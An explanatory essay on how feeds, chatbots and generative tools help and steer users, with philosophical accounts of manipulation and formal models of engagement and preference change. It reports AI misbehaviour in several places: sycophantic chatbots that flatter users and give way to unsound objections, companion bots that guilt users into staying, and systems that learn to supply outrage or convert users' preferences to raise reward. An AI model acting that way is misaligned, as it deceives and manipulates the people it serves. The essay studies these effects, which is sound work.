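# How AI systems both empower and manipulate people in everyday online life

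## How feeds, chatbots and generative tools can help and steer the same person

Most people encounter artificial intelligence online through recommender systems, chatbots and generative tools. A recommender system chooses and orders items such as posts, videos or products for each user, and on social media its output is the feed. A chatbot is a system that holds conversations using a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. A generative tool is any AI system that produces text, code, images or other work for the user, so a chatbot is also a generative tool when someone asks it to write something. People use these systems to find information and get things done, but the systems can also hold people's attention for longer than they meant to give it, shift their beliefs and make choices for them. Researchers in computer science, philosophy and psychology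 study when these systems help and steer people at the same time, and how much they do of each.

Suppose a woman does not want to move cities for her partner's new job and has put off telling him for a week. She explains this briefly to a chatbot and asks for a message she could send. The reply is calm and well organised. It says her career needs to come first for now, which she had never put to herself in those words. She sends it unchanged. Waiting for his answer is unpleasant, so she opens a video app, planning to watch for five minutes, and stays on it for forty.

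She gained something from both. The chatbot helped her start the conversation she was avoiding, probably in better words than she would have found late at night, and the videos were funny. She may also have lost something less obvious. People partly work out what they think by working out what to say, and the chatbot did some of that for her with only one side of the story. Her partner will now answer a position she may not hold. The extra thirty-five minutes also took time from something else, perhaps sleep. But these may not be losses. If the sentence about her career is what she had meant all along, the chatbot helped her as a good friend would with a difficult letter, and if she needed the distraction, the time was well spent. An onlooker couldn't tell from the message or the forty minutes whether she had lost anything.

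*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the first half of that evening in real conversations. The study examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for disempowerment potential, meaning signs that the user could end up with inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that are not their own, or actions that do not fit their values. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete scripts for personal messages on value-laden matters, which users appeared to send word for word. Severe forms of disempowerment potential appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were substantially more common in conversations about relationships or lifestyle, like the one that evening. For the scrolling, Esade's *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy* describes a very similar case, offered as an illustration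 rather than a measured finding, in which a friend's link to a funny video leads to half an hour of clips.

### How the systems work

A feed starts from far more posts than anyone could read. On X, formerly Twitter, the software gathers candidates from accounts the user follows and from a global pool of posts by everyone else. A model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, and the final score, as X explains in the documentation for its published code, is a weighted combination of those predictions. Engagement here means measured activity such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. In symbols:

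score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on the post, and each w is the weight given to that action. If a like had a weight of 1 and a reply had a weight of 10, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.30. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply would score 0.45 and appear higher in the feed, although the user is only a quarter as likely to like it. People reply to things that annoy them as well as to things they enjoy, so the choice of weights matters a good deal.

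*Twitter showed us its algorithm*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says Twitter was the first major platform to publish its ranking formula. In August 2026 the company released much more, including the parameters that weight the different signals, according to a TechCrunch story carried on Slashdot. The Knight First Amendment Institute cautioned that doubling a post's score does not double its audience, because reach depends on a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, and only the company can run the tests that would measure it. Outsiders can therefore learn from the code how the feed ranks posts, but very little about how it affects the people reading them.

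A feed can exploit attention. The woman's forty minutes count as engagement whether or not she regrets them, unless the company also predicts regret and gives it weight. Economists would say the feed works from her revealed preferences (what her behaviour suggests she wants), which can differ from her stated preferences (what she says she wants). This difference is one reason a feed tuned to engagement can leave its users worse off.

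Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it is good at predicting each next fragment of a word from the ones before. This gives the model fluent language and a lot of knowledge, but it only continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. The second stage turns it into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these ratings to train a separate preference model that predicts which answers people will rate highly, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. They need the preference model because people could never judge the millions of answers that training requires. Developers also use other methods, such as training on problems with checkable answers, but a message to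 a partner has no correct answer to check against.

Ratings are a weak point because a rater judges an answer on reading it and never finds out how the partner replied. If raters tend to like agreement, the preference model will reflect that, and tuning will pass it on to the chatbot. The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. A chatbot can exploit belief in this way because people bring it questions they cannot settle alone, when they are least able to check the answer.

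Generative tools differ in the decisions that users hand over to them, not necessarily in their machinery. Someone who asks for a finished message lets the tool choose the tone, the order of the reasons and what to leave out. Delegating these decisions creates an opening for exploitation, which can matter even when the work is good. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people's own selections with those that AI agents (software that acts on a user's behalf) made for them. A generic agent's selections were much less distinctive than people's own, by about 2.2 standard deviations. Personalised agents kept people more distinct from one another but narrowed the range of each person's choices, and participants with unusual or varied taste were generally no more likely than anyone else to get unusual or varied selections. How much the agents reduced the variety in people's choices depended on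 design, such as whether the agent picked all the items at once or one at a time.

Personalised writing tools can have a similar downside for users. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) examines a tool that tailored its writing suggestions to the passages people had highlighted while reading. Participants with the personalised version highlighted more. This would look like deeper reading to anyone who only counted highlights, but participants did it to give the tool material, not to understand the text. They also handed in work about 100 words shorter and reported less autonomy, ownership and credit for the result. Those last three are feelings, and a shorter text is not always worse.

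Systems and weaknesses don't match one to one. A feed can shift beliefs through what it shows, and a companion chatbot (one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support) can hold attention for hours.

### Agency, autonomy and manipulation

Agency is a person's ability to act effectively on the world in pursuit of their goals. Perceived agency is how capable the person feels, which may differ from what they can actually do. Autonomy is governing oneself by one's own beliefs and values. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* defines autonomy as self-government, which it explains as developing one's own sense of value, deciding what matters most and acting accordingly. People are empowered when they can know, decide or do more in ways that serve their own values.

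The message raised the woman's agency, since she did something she had been failing to do for a week. It may also have lowered her autonomy, depending on whether the priority it gave to her career was really hers. If it was, the message empowered her. If it wasn't, she became more effective at pursuing something she had not chosen, and a measure of agency alone would show only a gain.

Persuasion is any attempt, fair or unfair, to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. A working definition of manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers have several rival definitions, some of which require intent. A chatbot informs the woman's judgement when it lists costs of moving that she had overlooked. If it assures her that any decent partner would accept her decision, and does so because reassuring answers scored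 well in training, it bypasses her judgement. This fits the working definition even if nobody at the company intended it.

Often a single feature both helps and steers a person. *Human autonomy with AI in the loop* applies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of autonomy as self-control to recommender systems. It finds that they can strengthen a person's control over a decision by filtering information, but can also act as a remote control, reducing the person's freedom to act. It is hard to see how a designer could keep the first effect and fully remove the second, because a filter helps by hiding most things, and whoever sets it decides what stays visible. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser argues that algorithms increasingly determine choice architecture, the setting in which people decide, including which options they see and how those options look.

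The effect on autonomy also depends on which aspect of it we mean. In *Autonomy and Algorithms*, Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues (2025) observe that algorithms can aid a decision while constricting choice. They distinguish between approaches to autonomy, including freedom of choice and authenticity. A video app could preserve the woman's freedom of choice by keeping every video one search away, yet over some months change what she thinks of searching for.

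### From mobile phones to personalised choice

Researchers were describing consumer technology as both helpful and troublesome long before recommender feeds. For *Paradoxes of Technology*, Mick and Fournier (1998) held long, repeated interviews with 29 households, some of them first-time owners of the products in question, about living with technological products and coping with them. They found that products that solved problems for people also created new ones, and they treated this as a lasting feature of ownership that people manage.

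Mobile phones made the pattern sharper. *Friend or Foe?* (Jarvenpaa, Lang and Tuunainen, 2005) drew on 33 focus groups with 222 users in Finland, Japan, Hong Kong and the United States, all held in 2001, when people used mobile phones mostly for talking. It identified eight paradoxes, the first being empowerment and enslavement. Nearly everyone praised being able to manage work, family and friends from anywhere, but the same connection let everyone else reach them. An older woman called her phone a tremendous safety device and added, "But I should be controlling it, not it controlling me." Another participant, on a trip to Macau without a phone, grew tense whenever one rang nearby. Some of the other paradoxes still seem current. Relying on an electronic memory might weaken one's own, and being able to rearrange meetings easily could make people arrive later and spend less time together.

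Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013), in *The Autonomy Paradox*, explained how a tool that feels freeing to each user can leave all of them less free. They studied professionals who used mobile email. In the short term, each one gained flexibility, peace of mind and control over interactions, and saw the choice to work anywhere at any time as evidence of autonomy. But as they answered messages in the evening, colleagues and clients came to expect evening replies. No single decision to reply was a mistake, but together these decisions created a norm of availability that made it harder to disconnect, and the professionals ended up working everywhere, all the time.

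More recent writers locate the cause in software rather than in other people. *AI Personalization Paradox* credits Ontanon and Zhu with the phrase "personalization paradox", which describes how fitting a service to someone's interests also directs their decisions and narrows the options they see. *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing*, a researcher's post about an article in the journal AI and Ethics, reuses the term "autonomy paradox" for much the same thing. The argument is roughly that feeds rank what people see, recommenders filter what they consider, and interfaces highlight some options and hide others. These systems don't force anyone or remove any option, so people still feel free, and even freer than before because the choices suit them so well. But the selection has already shaped which alternatives they notice, and therefore the preferences they form. People have less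 control over how their preferences form than they feel they have, yet they remain responsible for the outcome. If this is right, telling users that a system is steering them may not be enough.

The post presents this as an idea drawn from reading and everyday observation, with no experiment or dataset behind it. Its opening claim, that people have become remarkably predictable, proves little about autonomy, since a man who has ordered the same coffee for ten years is perfectly predictable and no less autonomous. Its point about noticing is stronger. If a platform could change what someone wants by changing what they see, and the person still believed the desire was their own, they would lose some real self-government without feeling the loss. Whether this happens often is an empirical question.

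The phrase "autonomy paradox" has kept spreading. LSE's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) summarises an article by the political scientists Chris Anderson and Elena Pro that applies it to citizens who use AI to make sense of politics. The tools can make it easier to take part while weakening people's independent judgement, or help people reflect while limiting how well they can act on their conclusions. The consultant Tony Bader, in *The autonomy paradox*, uses the phrase to describe the position of someone who formally approves a decision after an AI system has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default.

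The phone users of 2001 felt the old paradoxes and knew what was bothering them; one compared constant availability to an electronic ankle chain. On the newer account, people may feel nothing at all, so asking them is no longer enough, and every other method has its own limits. Theory can show that, under stated assumptions, a system tuned to please its users will also steer them, but it cannot establish how often those assumptions hold. Experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds or chatbots can detect an influence that no participant noticed, but they usually run for a limited time, often use tasks the researchers chose, and report averages that may not fit any individual. Logs record what people typed when no experimenter had set them a task. Logs like those that Sharma and colleagues analysed would include the woman's request, the chatbot's script and perhaps a hint that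 she sent it, but not her partner's answer or the message she would have written alone. Only interviews and surveys can show whether she recognises the sentence about her career as her own, although she may recognise it partly because she read it and pressed send.

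## Philosophical accounts of manipulation and autonomy

Philosophers disagree about what the many kinds of influence that exploit or bypass someone's judgement have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts with an everyday example. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has run out of reasons to give her and is unwilling to use force, but he can still exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, undermine her trust in her own judgement or threaten to sulk. Most people would call these tactics manipulation, even though exaggeration works only if Tonya doesn't notice it and nagging is obvious. Most definitions treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each fits some of Irving's tactics better than others.

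### Hidden influence and careless influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as especially influential. On their account, one person manipulates another by swaying a decision in a way the other doesn't notice and would find hard to notice even if they tried. They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they tempt her, but she can see what they are doing and consider it when she decides. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober as a result, they have manipulated her, even though she agrees that she shouldn't drink. Because they hid the scheme, she couldn't take it into account. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also require that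 someone intended to hide the influence.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation often happens in the open. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she cancels the trip anyway. In Klenk's online version, a marketing expert called Zaire sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows why they are there and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt whether she should stay childless.

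He also raises an objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about such cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Whether a car salesman is manipulating a customer then depends on how perceptive the customer is, and the obvious remedy is to train customers rather than restrain the salesman. Defenders could reply that trying to hide the influence is enough, which covers the salesman but not the father, who hid nothing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that if the daughter could not resist the guilt trip, her father coerced her, and if she could, she acted on a bad reason. This is consistent, but it means the guilt trip isn't manipulation, when most people would expect it to be.

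Klenk puts carelessness in place of hiddenness. On his definition, an action is manipulative if and only if two things are true:

- the manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something, by some method; and
- the manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The definition concerns how the manipulator chose the method. A parent who bribes a child to brush her teeth knows that the child has excellent reasons to do it, but uses the bribe because it works. Klenk counts this as manipulation but thinks manipulating young children is often fine. Even giving someone good arguments can be manipulation. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk discusses Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks such arguments will win the election.

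Klenk's definition counts very many ordinary sales as manipulative, because sellers seldom care whether their pitch shows buyers the reasons for or against buying. Klenk accepts this and replies that calling something manipulative leaves open whether it is wrong. That saves the definition, but it also means that someone who learns that a feed is manipulative in this sense still doesn't know whether the feed is wrong to work that way.

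### Manipulation that nobody intended

These accounts all assume a manipulator with aims, which makes them hard to apply to software. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), which draws on a paper by Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues, gives an invented example. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and adverts that people will find interesting, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views extreme right-wing videos calling for insurrection, next to adverts for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others are horrified but can't look away. The engineer did not expect this. Something seems to have manipulated the horrified viewers, but it is hard to name a person who did.

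If manipulation requires no intention at all, the definition covers too many cases. Pepp and her colleagues describe Daniel, a man three months sober, who sees a stranger in a restaurant who resembles his former drinking partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's face has influenced him in a way that bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated anyone. They therefore add a second condition, so that behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people by bypassing their rational decision-making and this tendency is part of the reason the behaviour exists. The stranger would look the same whatever the effect on Daniel, whereas the algorithm shows those videos partly because they keep people watching for longer than they would have chosen on reflection.

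This condition suits machine learning well because training keeps whatever behavior raises the score. If outrage holds people's attention, the system can learn to supply outrage even if no one planned it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) focuses on this kind of manipulation, on the grounds that systems increasingly have abilities their designers neither foresaw nor intended. Klenk makes a similar change in his later work, asking what function an influence has instead of what anyone meant by it. He now calls the view "indifference" because "careless" suggested that manipulators were sloppy. His example is YouTube's "watch next" system, whose function is to keep people watching, and which offers a video whether or not doing so shows them any reason to watch it.

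There may still be human intentions behind the manipulation. Klenk quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, who said its makers knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology. But the connection between a founder's ambition and the particular video that kept someone awake is indirect and hard to trace. In Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt go further and treat manipulation by engagement-maximising systems as emergent, closer to collective action than to any individual's plan.

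Pepp and her colleagues think companies bear more responsibility if an algorithm can manipulate people without anyone intending it. A company then cannot defend itself by saying its engineers meant no harm, and it has to take precautions before releasing the system.

### Where the accounts disagree

The differences are easier to see in three examples: a video app that plays the next clip automatically, a chatbot that lists several true advantages and no drawbacks when asked about buying an electric car, and a companion chatbot that begs its user to stay when he says goodnight, as some companion apps do.

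| Manipulation is… | Autoplay feed | True but one-sided answer | Companion that pleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden influence | Not the autoplay; perhaps the choice of clip | Yes, if someone meant to conceal the drawbacks | Only if it deceives him |
| careless or indifferent influence | Yes | Yes, unless the aim was to show the buyer his reasons | Yes |
| influence that bypasses reason | Yes, for viewers who stay longer than they would choose on reflection | Doubtful | Doubtful |
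| pressure | No | No | Yes |

Autoplay is hard to classify as manipulation under the hidden-influence account. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum judged a similar practice, Uber's lining up of a driver's next ride before the current one has ended, not obviously manipulative because drivers understand what is happening. Viewers can likewise see that another clip has started. They can't see why the app picked that clip, however, and the choice would count as manipulative under this account if a company deliberately selected clips using signs that a viewer was tired or unhappy. Under Pepp and her colleagues' version, the verdict depends partly on whether people watch for longer than they would have chosen, which will vary from one viewer to the next.

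In the electric car example, whether the chatbot's one-sided answer is manipulative depends largely on why it is one-sided. If a dealer set up the chatbot to leave out the drawbacks, the dealer has hidden something, and the answer is manipulative on the hidden-influence account. If the chatbot leaves them out because raters liked encouraging answers, nobody has hidden anything, so the answer is not manipulative on that account, although the buyer gets the same one-sided information. On the indifference view, both cases are manipulation. Accounts based on bypassing reason are hard to apply here, since the buyer may be reasoning perfectly well from a bad sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that choosing which accurate information to present can be manipulative, but this fits better with accounts of manipulation as trickery.

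The pleading companion is nearly the opposite case, because nothing about "please don't leave me" is hidden. If the user thinks the chatbot will be lonely, the plea has probably given him a false belief, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count nearly all deception as manipulation. If he knows that software is keeping him in the app but still feels too guilty to close it, their account gives no grounds for objecting to the plea. On the pressure view, the plea is wrong either way. That seems right, because Irving would be manipulating Tonya if he pleaded with her like this, whether or not she saw through him.

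In her chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Barnhill warns philosophers against getting bogged down in such questions. She suggests asking what worries people when they call an online influence manipulative, and then whether the worry is justified. This advice works rather well for these cases. People worry that autoplay wastes their time, that the chatbot's answer gives the buyer a false impression, and that the companion makes its user feel guilty about going to bed. Researchers can look for each of these effects without agreeing on a definition of manipulation, and finding one of them in an experiment provides very little evidence about the others.

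### Acting effectively and acting on one's own values

*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) distinguishes two dimensions of autonomy. Agency is the effective capacity to carry out one's decisions, and authenticity requires that the beliefs and values behind those decisions really be one's own. An AI system that improves one may leave the other unchanged or damage it.

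Agency is fairly easy to recognise, since one can check whether people did what they set out to do. It is much harder to say what makes a value someone's own. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt proposed an answer based on how a person's desires fit together. People want things, and they also wish that certain wants, and not others, would move them to act. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving had no hold on her acts on a desire she doesn't endorse when she lights up. Jongepier and Klenk admit to something similar. One of them installed pop-up warnings about screen time but happily clicks "Ignore warning for today". The other deleted email from a phone but keeps logging in through the browser.

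Frankfurt's test misses cases where a system changes both what a person desires and which desires she wants to have. If a system led someone who once disliked her scrolling to approve of it, her desires would fit together again and she would pass the test. John Christman therefore proposes that, roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it.

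These tests identify different problems for the woman in the opening example. The video app didn't change her values, but if she still thinks five minutes would have been right, she acted against them. With the message, the doubt is whether putting her career first is her own value. Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment covers both problems. Frankfurt would ask whether she now endorses putting her career first. Christman would also want her to consider how a chatbot trained on ratings came to suggest it. If this doesn't trouble her and she says the chatbot put it better than she could, then it only helped her express a value that is hers on either test.

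A person can gain agency and lose authenticity without making any single bad decision. Imagine a doctor whose software ranks treatments by expected survival. It is usually right, so she decides faster and more of her patients live. Over a few years she comes to give survival more weight against comfort, because every list she reads is ranked by survival. She never decided to change her mind, and her results give her no reason to reconsider. Stefan Buijsman and his co-authors, who examined cases from medicine, finance and education, warn of unconscious value shifts of this kind, and add that users often lack reliable signs that a system has failed. Probably no one would object to the shift in the doctor's values, because the software has improved her results on the measure everyone watches.

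### Whether the paradox is a contradiction

A system can empower and manipulate the same person without contradiction. It would be contradictory only if the person gained and lost the same thing, in the same respect, at the same time, which seldom happens in the examples. The doctor gained speed and accuracy but may have lost some control over her own priorities, which is a different ability. Gains and losses can also come at different times. Someone who lets a chatbot write every difficult message has an easier week but may find in a year that she can't start one without it.

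Individuals can also gain from a technology while the group loses. In Mazmanian and colleagues' study, mobile email gave each professional more flexibility, and the loss came from everyone's replies combined. On a larger scale, a feed may help a voter follow public affairs while the company that runs it gains influence over what millions of voters see. This matters even if no voter is worse informed, because the loss concerns who has power over public debate.

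The paradox is still a practical difficulty for designers, even though it is not a contradiction. The woman's chatbot could have asked her some questions before writing anything, but she might well have closed it and gone to bed without sending the message.

The paradox would also disappear if the gain were not real. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) come close to arguing this in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, where they claim that chatbots provide an illusion of high user agency. They grant that chatbots look empowering, since people can ask for almost anything in their own words and regenerate an answer they dislike. But a search engine typically returns a range of sources, while a chatbot usually returns one answer, having already chosen what to include and whose view to emphasise. The answer reads as objective, so the user doesn't see that a choice was made. Switching to another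 chatbot may not help. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which models from several families were asked for a metaphor for time, and all gave one of the same two metaphors. When a chatbot ends by suggesting what to ask next, it offers a choice of directions without hinting that the user could dispute the answer.

Whether AI empowers people or only seems to depends largely on how agency is defined. Ghosh and colleagues define "user agency" as the capacity to direct one's interactions with AI, exercise informed judgement over the results and shape the conditions under which AI is developed and deployed. Hardly anyone can shape how search engines or cars are developed and deployed either, so chatbots were bound to fall short of this definition. If agency means acting effectively in pursuit of one's goals, chatbots often do increase it. For example, a tenant who gets her boiler fixed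 by sending her landlord a letter written with a chatbot has gained agency in this sense.

The argument is more convincing about informed judgement, though the comparison makes search engines look better than they are. A ranked list also reflects choices that users can't see, and no search engine will produce the best case against its own top result on request. Ghosh and colleagues in effect reply that disputing a chatbot's answer takes skill and may not change the answer much. Sycophancy creates the opposite problem, because a sycophantic chatbot gives way at the first objection, whether or not it is sound. The user learns nothing from winning the argument and still can't tell whether the original answer was right, which also supports Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion.

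"Illusion" is also a claim about what users believe. To establish it, someone would have to measure how much control people think they have and compare it with what they can actually do. Ghosh and colleagues don't make that comparison, arguing instead from the design of chatbots and from other people's studies. The metaphors for time are also not much of a loss to any one person, who may be happy with either. The loss is collective, and appears when a million people use the same two. Ghosh and colleagues accept that there is credible evidence of benefits in some sectors, but stress that these are uneven and go mostly to people who are already well paid. On balance, chatbots seem to make people more able to get things done without making them equally able to judge the result. The illusion arises when people take getting more done as proof that they can judge the result.

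### Objections

Some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, but this doesn't determine whether a particular use of it is acceptable. Some critics think the worry about manipulation wrongly assumes that choices can be free of influence. Cafeterias have to put something at eye level, doctors have to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and every feed needs some order, and even chronological order favours whoever posts most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who uses the crowding to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

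The reply is sound within limits. It works best where a system singles people out and learns what influences them, as the man on the subway singled out his rival. How much such targeting adds is an empirical question, however, and in Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024), Klenk, who takes the danger seriously, describes the effect of personalised targeting as contested and, if anything, small. The objection also makes a useful point: anyone who says that a feed steers people should be able to name what they are comparing it with, since there is no neutral feed to use as a baseline.

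Another objection is that these theories make users sound helpless. People train their feeds by skipping what they dislike, get chatbots to argue against them, and find uses that no designer had in mind. A good theory has to allow for this. But knowing how a system works may not be enough to resist it. Klenk imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion, and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still comes away from the site more resentful of the media and the left. Klenk designed this example so that Marianne's knowledge would fail, though, and Jongepier and Klenk's own experience of ignoring warnings covers only two people. Examples like these can't show how often understanding a system protects people.

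The most uncomfortable objection is that these accounts are paternalistic. Telling someone that a preference isn't really hers means claiming to know her better than she does, and people have often said such things about tastes they looked down on. But critics can object to how a company influences people without judging what those people want. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum take this approach, recommending that critics examine practices such as concealment and the targeting of weaknesses instead of trying to determine whether a given person has been manipulated. Tests like Christman's also let the person judge for herself, since an outsider can tell her how she acquired a desire but she decides whether she minds having acquired it that way.

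Letting a person judge whether an influence undermined her autonomy works less well when the influence has also changed the values she judges by. A man might start the year wanting to read more novels and, after some months with a very well-tuned feed, mostly want to watch short videos about restoring boats. When someone explains to him how this happened, he doesn't mind at all. He has lost something by the values he held in January, but gained a hobby by the ones he holds now. Christman's test relies on his current values because those are the ones he reflects with, and it isn't obvious that they should settle the question.

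## Mathematical models of systems that please and steer their users

The case of the man who came to love videos about restoring boats is hard to judge partly because it leaves out how much he got from each video, what he would otherwise have done with the time, and what the company was trying to increase. A mathematical model has to specify all of these, which makes it easier to see what a conclusion depends on.

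### Why longer use need not mean greater benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a company that judges its feed by how long people stay to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The host assumes that people eat what they want to eat, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to benefit but can see only what they do.

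They divide the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen and, if it appeals, goes straight on to the next item. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and gets to decide whether to leave only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. Only the reflective self's gains count as the user's benefit. Four quantities then describe a session:

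- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she still wants more;
- W is what the time spent on one item would have been worth elsewhere;
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more;
- p is the probability that an item grips the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

The user first watches for as long as she would choose to on reflection. This takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. After that the items are worth nothing to her, but she can't leave until one fails to grip her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two parts together gives:

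expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness, p, increases how much the user watches and reduces her net benefit. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5. With no moreishness, the user watches two items and gains 4. If p rises to 0.5, she watches three and gains 3. At 0.75 she watches five and gains 1, and at 0.8 she watches six and gains nothing. If p goes any higher, she would lose by opening the app, so she stops opening it. Viewing therefore climbs steadily and then drops to zero, much as some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

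Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If p is zero and q is 0.8, the user again watches five items on average but gains 10 instead of 1. A company that measured only average session length could not tell these two feeds apart.

In the model, the feed that maximises viewing is close to the best one for the user if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Where the two feeds differ, the one that maximises viewing must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer with less valuable items. Companies could also look beyond session length for signs of moreish content. Content is probably moreish if sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, or if many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break.

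The model's conclusions depend heavily on counting only the reflective self. Someone who meant to do her accounts but laughed at videos for an hour hasn't obviously made a mistake, and the model has no way to represent her being glad she did it. The model also assumes that her tastes stay fixed and that she can predict fairly well how much a visit will benefit her, including how long she will be stuck there. A person who repeatedly underestimates how long she will be stuck could keep using a feed that makes her worse off.

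### Compared with what?

A feed can leave its user worse off than she might have been even if nothing in it is moreish. In a hypothetical example, each item takes up time worth 1 to the user, p is zero, and she continues after each item with probability q, so she expects to see 1/(1 − q) items.

| | Value per item | q | Items seen | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 |
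| Feed B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 × (1.1 − 1) = 1 |

A company that maximises engagement will choose Feed B, which keeps the user for five times as many items. She is better off by 1 with Feed B than with no feed, but worse off by 3 than with Feed A. For example, if she wants to fix a tap, Feed A might show her a short, clear video, while Feed B might spread the same advice over a long series.

She may well regret nothing. Each item on Feed B was worth slightly more to her than what she would have done instead, so she could truthfully say in a survey that the time was well spent. An experiment that took the feed away would show that it had been helping her, while one that replaced it with Feed A would show that it had been holding her back, and both results would be correct. Similarly, the chatbot's script for the message about moving cities may be much better than another week of silence but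 worse than what the woman would have written if the chatbot had asked her a few questions first.

What people would do without the system also differs from person to person. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an enrichment value, which is what the user really gets from it, and a temptation value, which is its pull at the moment of choice. The user picks whichever option has the highest score:

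score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight she gives to enrichment when she chooses. Her options always include one thing outside the platform. Recommending only worthy items therefore tends to fail, as one of the three found after ordering *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returning it unwatched four months later. (He or she finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.)

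If someone would otherwise spend the evening scrolling through bad news, the recommender should offer something good that is also tempting enough to keep them from doing so. For a student who is putting off revision, it should offer nothing very tempting, or nothing at all. In simulations and on a public set of film ratings, a recommender built on this model did better than ones that ignored temptation. But it needs at least a rough estimate of how good each person's alternatives are, and a company learns very little about those from activity on its own app.

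### When a system can change what people want

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's preferences stay fixed, unlike those of the man with the boat videos. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let preferences change. They start from a standard model of decisions over time, in which a system takes an action a, the world moves from state s to state s′, and the system receives a score, called a reward. They add θ, the person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state of mind θ would give to that step. Because the action can change θ as well as the world, a person may score the same action differently before and after it is taken.

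In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he scores that step at −100. But the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each later step that shows him more at +100. If each step counts as Bob judges it at the time, the total after n steps is −100 + 100(n − 1), which is zero after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. For any plan of three steps or more, the highest total comes from converting Bob and keeping him converted, even if nobody intended this. Recommender systems that maximise total engagement over time have much the same objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

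Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return from the second to the first. If the changed person would give a higher long-run average score than the system could ever get from the unchanged one, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person. The theorem doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so it would also cover a piano teacher whose pupil comes to love practising. They accept this, and point out that retelling Bob's story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome.

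Making the system plan less far ahead only partly solves the problem. It removes the incentive to convert Bob, because the later gains that would outweigh the early loss fall outside the planning period. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately, while the resulting loss of trust shows up only over a longer period, which was one reason YouTube explored longer planning.

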